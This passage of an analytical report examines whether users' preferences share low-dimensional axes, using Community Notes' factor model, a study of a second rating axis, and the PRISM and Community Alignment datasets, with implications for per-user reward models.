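Measurement error could still account for part of the 42%. Respondents saw the same wording in both waves, so a person who misread a question in January may have misread it again in February, and the model would count the misreading as a stable opinion. Rewording some questions in the second wave would have separated misreadings from stable opinions.

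A per-user reward model needs to predict single choices. Averaging over a user's history can locate that user more precisely on an axis, but it doesn't raise the 62% accuracy with which the axis can predict the user's next choice.

### The factor behind Community Notes

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. The platform wants to publish notes that people with different views find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that selects them. It predicts user u's rating of note n, coded 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

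r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is the user's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n are single numbers that place the user and the note on the same axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero.

The model minimizes squared error plus a penalty of 0.15 times the squared intercepts and 0.03 times the squared factors. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as factors, the fit explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose μ is 0.5, users have factors of +0.7 or −0.7, and a note has a factor of +0.7. With both intercepts at zero, the predicted ratings are 0.99 from users who share the note's viewpoint and 0.01 from the others. If nine of the note's ten raters share its viewpoint, 90% of them call it helpful, enough to pass the platform's earlier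 rule of 84%. But viewpoint explains all ten ratings, so the note's intercept stays near zero, well below the 0.40 that the 2022 version required for publication.

A personalized assistant would use the product f_u · f_n to give people what their side likes. Community Notes estimates this product to remove its effect from the ratings, then uses each note's intercept to decide whether to publish it. The intercept is close to what this report calls the population direction.

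The Community Notes model receives no information about anyone's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the model's factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it captures each country's main polarizing dimension. The factor aligns with left and right, and partly with hostility to elites.

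Wojcik and colleagues used only one factor because the pilot had only 124,241 usable ratings. They report that a second factor lowered the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073, a reduction they considered too small to justify the loss of interpretability. They call these figures root mean squared errors, but as such they would be remarkably low for ratings of 0 or 1. If the figures are actually mean squared errors, they are consistent with later results.

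### Evidence for a second axis

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model with up to three factors on a much larger dataset of 55.7 million public ratings by 531,000 people, holding out 2% of the ratings. The models' squared errors on the held-out ratings show how much each factor explains of the variation that the intercepts leave.

| Factors | Held-out root mean squared error | Reduction from the added factor, as a share of the intercepts-only squared error |
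|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | none |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.3% |

The note ratings are the best support for one main axis and a large remainder. About 59% of the squared error remains after three factors. The data include only one rating per person for any given note, so nobody can tell how much of that error is individual taste and how much is noise.

The spectrum of the fitted factors would have suggested a different number of dimensions. With three factors, the variance of the notes' positions split 36%, 33% and 31%, an effective rank of almost exactly 3, even though the third factor barely improved prediction. Andreou and Sirivianos also shuffled the rating values at random and fitted two factors to the result, which split the variance evenly despite predicting nothing. An elbow in a per-user reward model's singular values can likewise give the wrong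 number of dimensions.

To test whether people's positions carry over to new subjects, they estimated each rater's two coordinates from eight topics, leaving out COVID and Ukraine. They then held those coordinates fixed, placed the COVID and Ukraine notes using half of the ratings, and predicted the other half. On COVID notes, the error fell from 0.384 with intercepts alone to 0.335 with one coordinate and 0.271 with both. On Ukraine notes, it fell from 0.383 to 0.352 and then 0.282. Shuffling the second coordinate among raters removed its benefit.

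A rater's views on elections and guns help to predict their verdicts on vaccines, and describing each rater with two numbers gives better predictions than using one. A low-rank model relies on this kind of structure. But the test placed each note using other people's ratings of that note, whereas a reward model has to place a new response from its text alone.

The meaning of the second axis is less clear. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. They had no direct measure of trust, and the second coordinate in the transfer test correlated only weakly, and about equally, with both axes of the main fit. A single political dimension can also produce two factors. If moderates like certain notes that both extremes dislike, a model that multiplies positions needs a second factor to represent that curved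 pattern. Curvature and leniency together explain about 10% of the second axis among active raters, and the regional or language group X assigns a rater to explains about 7%, so most of it remains unexplained.

The number of axes also depends on the subject. Notes on immigration, elections and guns spread almost entirely along the first axis, while notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread about equally along the first and second.

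Immigration stands out because it was the most idiosyncratic issue in the US survey. The difference probably comes from who is judging and what they judge. Note raters are volunteers, and the busiest 10% supply over 60% of the ratings, so they may resemble the survey's politically knowledgeable respondents, or even its legislators. The notes are also partisan to begin with, as an author's position on the first axis correlates at 0.54 with the position of their notes. The survey asked ordinary citizens what immigration policy should be, which leaves more room for combinations of views that fit neither side.

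### Political and value-laden AI responses

PRISM is the natural dataset to search for a political axis in judgements of AI responses, because its instructions steered most conversations towards personal values or controversial topics. Participants who asked similar questions about God preferred different answers, but with only one judgement per person, these differences could reflect either taste or noise.

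The deletion and wrong-user tests offer indirect evidence. If Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM sample had the usual mix of conversations, most of their held-out pairs came from the steered ones. A gain of 3 points on those pairs and none on the rest would have produced an overall gain of 2 points, but they found approximately zero. An axis as strong as the one in the US survey should have been detectable, since its typical shift of 1 in log-odds is about twice the smallest shift that can be usefully estimated from a participant's 15 pairs.

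PRISM users' choices therefore probably don't contain an axis this strong in a form the embedding represents. The users may still be as political as survey respondents. If every model answers a question about abortion with the same careful summary of both sides, a participant's choice will depend on length or tone. The embedding may also represent political stance poorly.

Fitting the three types of conversation separately would help distinguish these explanations, but it would leave a typical participant with about six comparisons per type. Even with the axis known in advance, six comparisons justify an extra weight only if it shifts log-odds by at least about 0.8, enough to move a probability from 50% to 69%. A political axis as strong as the one in surveys would meet that threshold, but one only as strong as the preference for prose over lists would not. Participants also chose their own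 controversial subjects, so a difference between types could come from the subjects rather than from how people judge them.

Community Alignment has the overlap that PRISM lacks, and its annotators are politically mixed, though they lean left. In the US, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. In Italy the figures were 27% and 9%, and in India both were about 18%. An uneven split weakens a political axis only moderately. Among annotators who chose a side, the American split retains about 90% of the variance of an even split, and the Italian split about 74%.

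The content is a bigger obstacle. The fixed prompts that many people judged exclude politics. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, did not name any value dimensions for the responses. They asked a Llama model for responses that represent diverse values and left the choice of contrasts to the model. They did name dimensions in a separate survey and in their tests of model output, which looked for traditional and survival values. These values come from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's map of world cultures, where one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

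Either approach limits which differences between annotators their choices can reveal. If every set of responses varied only along Inglehart and Welzel's two axes, a linear model could find at most two dimensions of disagreement, even among annotators who differed in twenty ways. A general request for diversity sets no fixed limit, but four responses still allow only three independent contrasts per prompt, and the Llama model may write similar contrasts each time. Community Notes avoids this problem because hundreds of thousands of people with opposing views write the notes.

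Average differences in how Democrats and Republicans rate AI answers are easy to misread, because even a large gap between the parties can explain little of the variation between individuals. In the *Birdwatch* survey, where respondents judged notes written by people rather than AI answers, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. If the two groups were the same size and the rates were exactly 80% and 50%, party would explain only about 10% of the variation in individual verdicts. Predicting "helpful" for everyone would be right 65% of the time, and taking each person's party into account would not improve that accuracy.

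Some of that gap may come from how strictly people rate, as in the safety ratings. A person who distrusts all fact-checking will rate every note lower, and we can't tell from that which notes they prefer. The same would be true of someone who distrusts AI assistants and scores every answer low.

A better measure is how much more each party likes one set of texts than another, because the comparison cancels out general distrust. In an earlier wave of the survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes chosen by their model with notes chosen by baseline methods. Democrats found the model's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. The 7-point difference suggests that the parties differ in which notes they find helpful, but by much less than the 30-point gap in their overall ratings.
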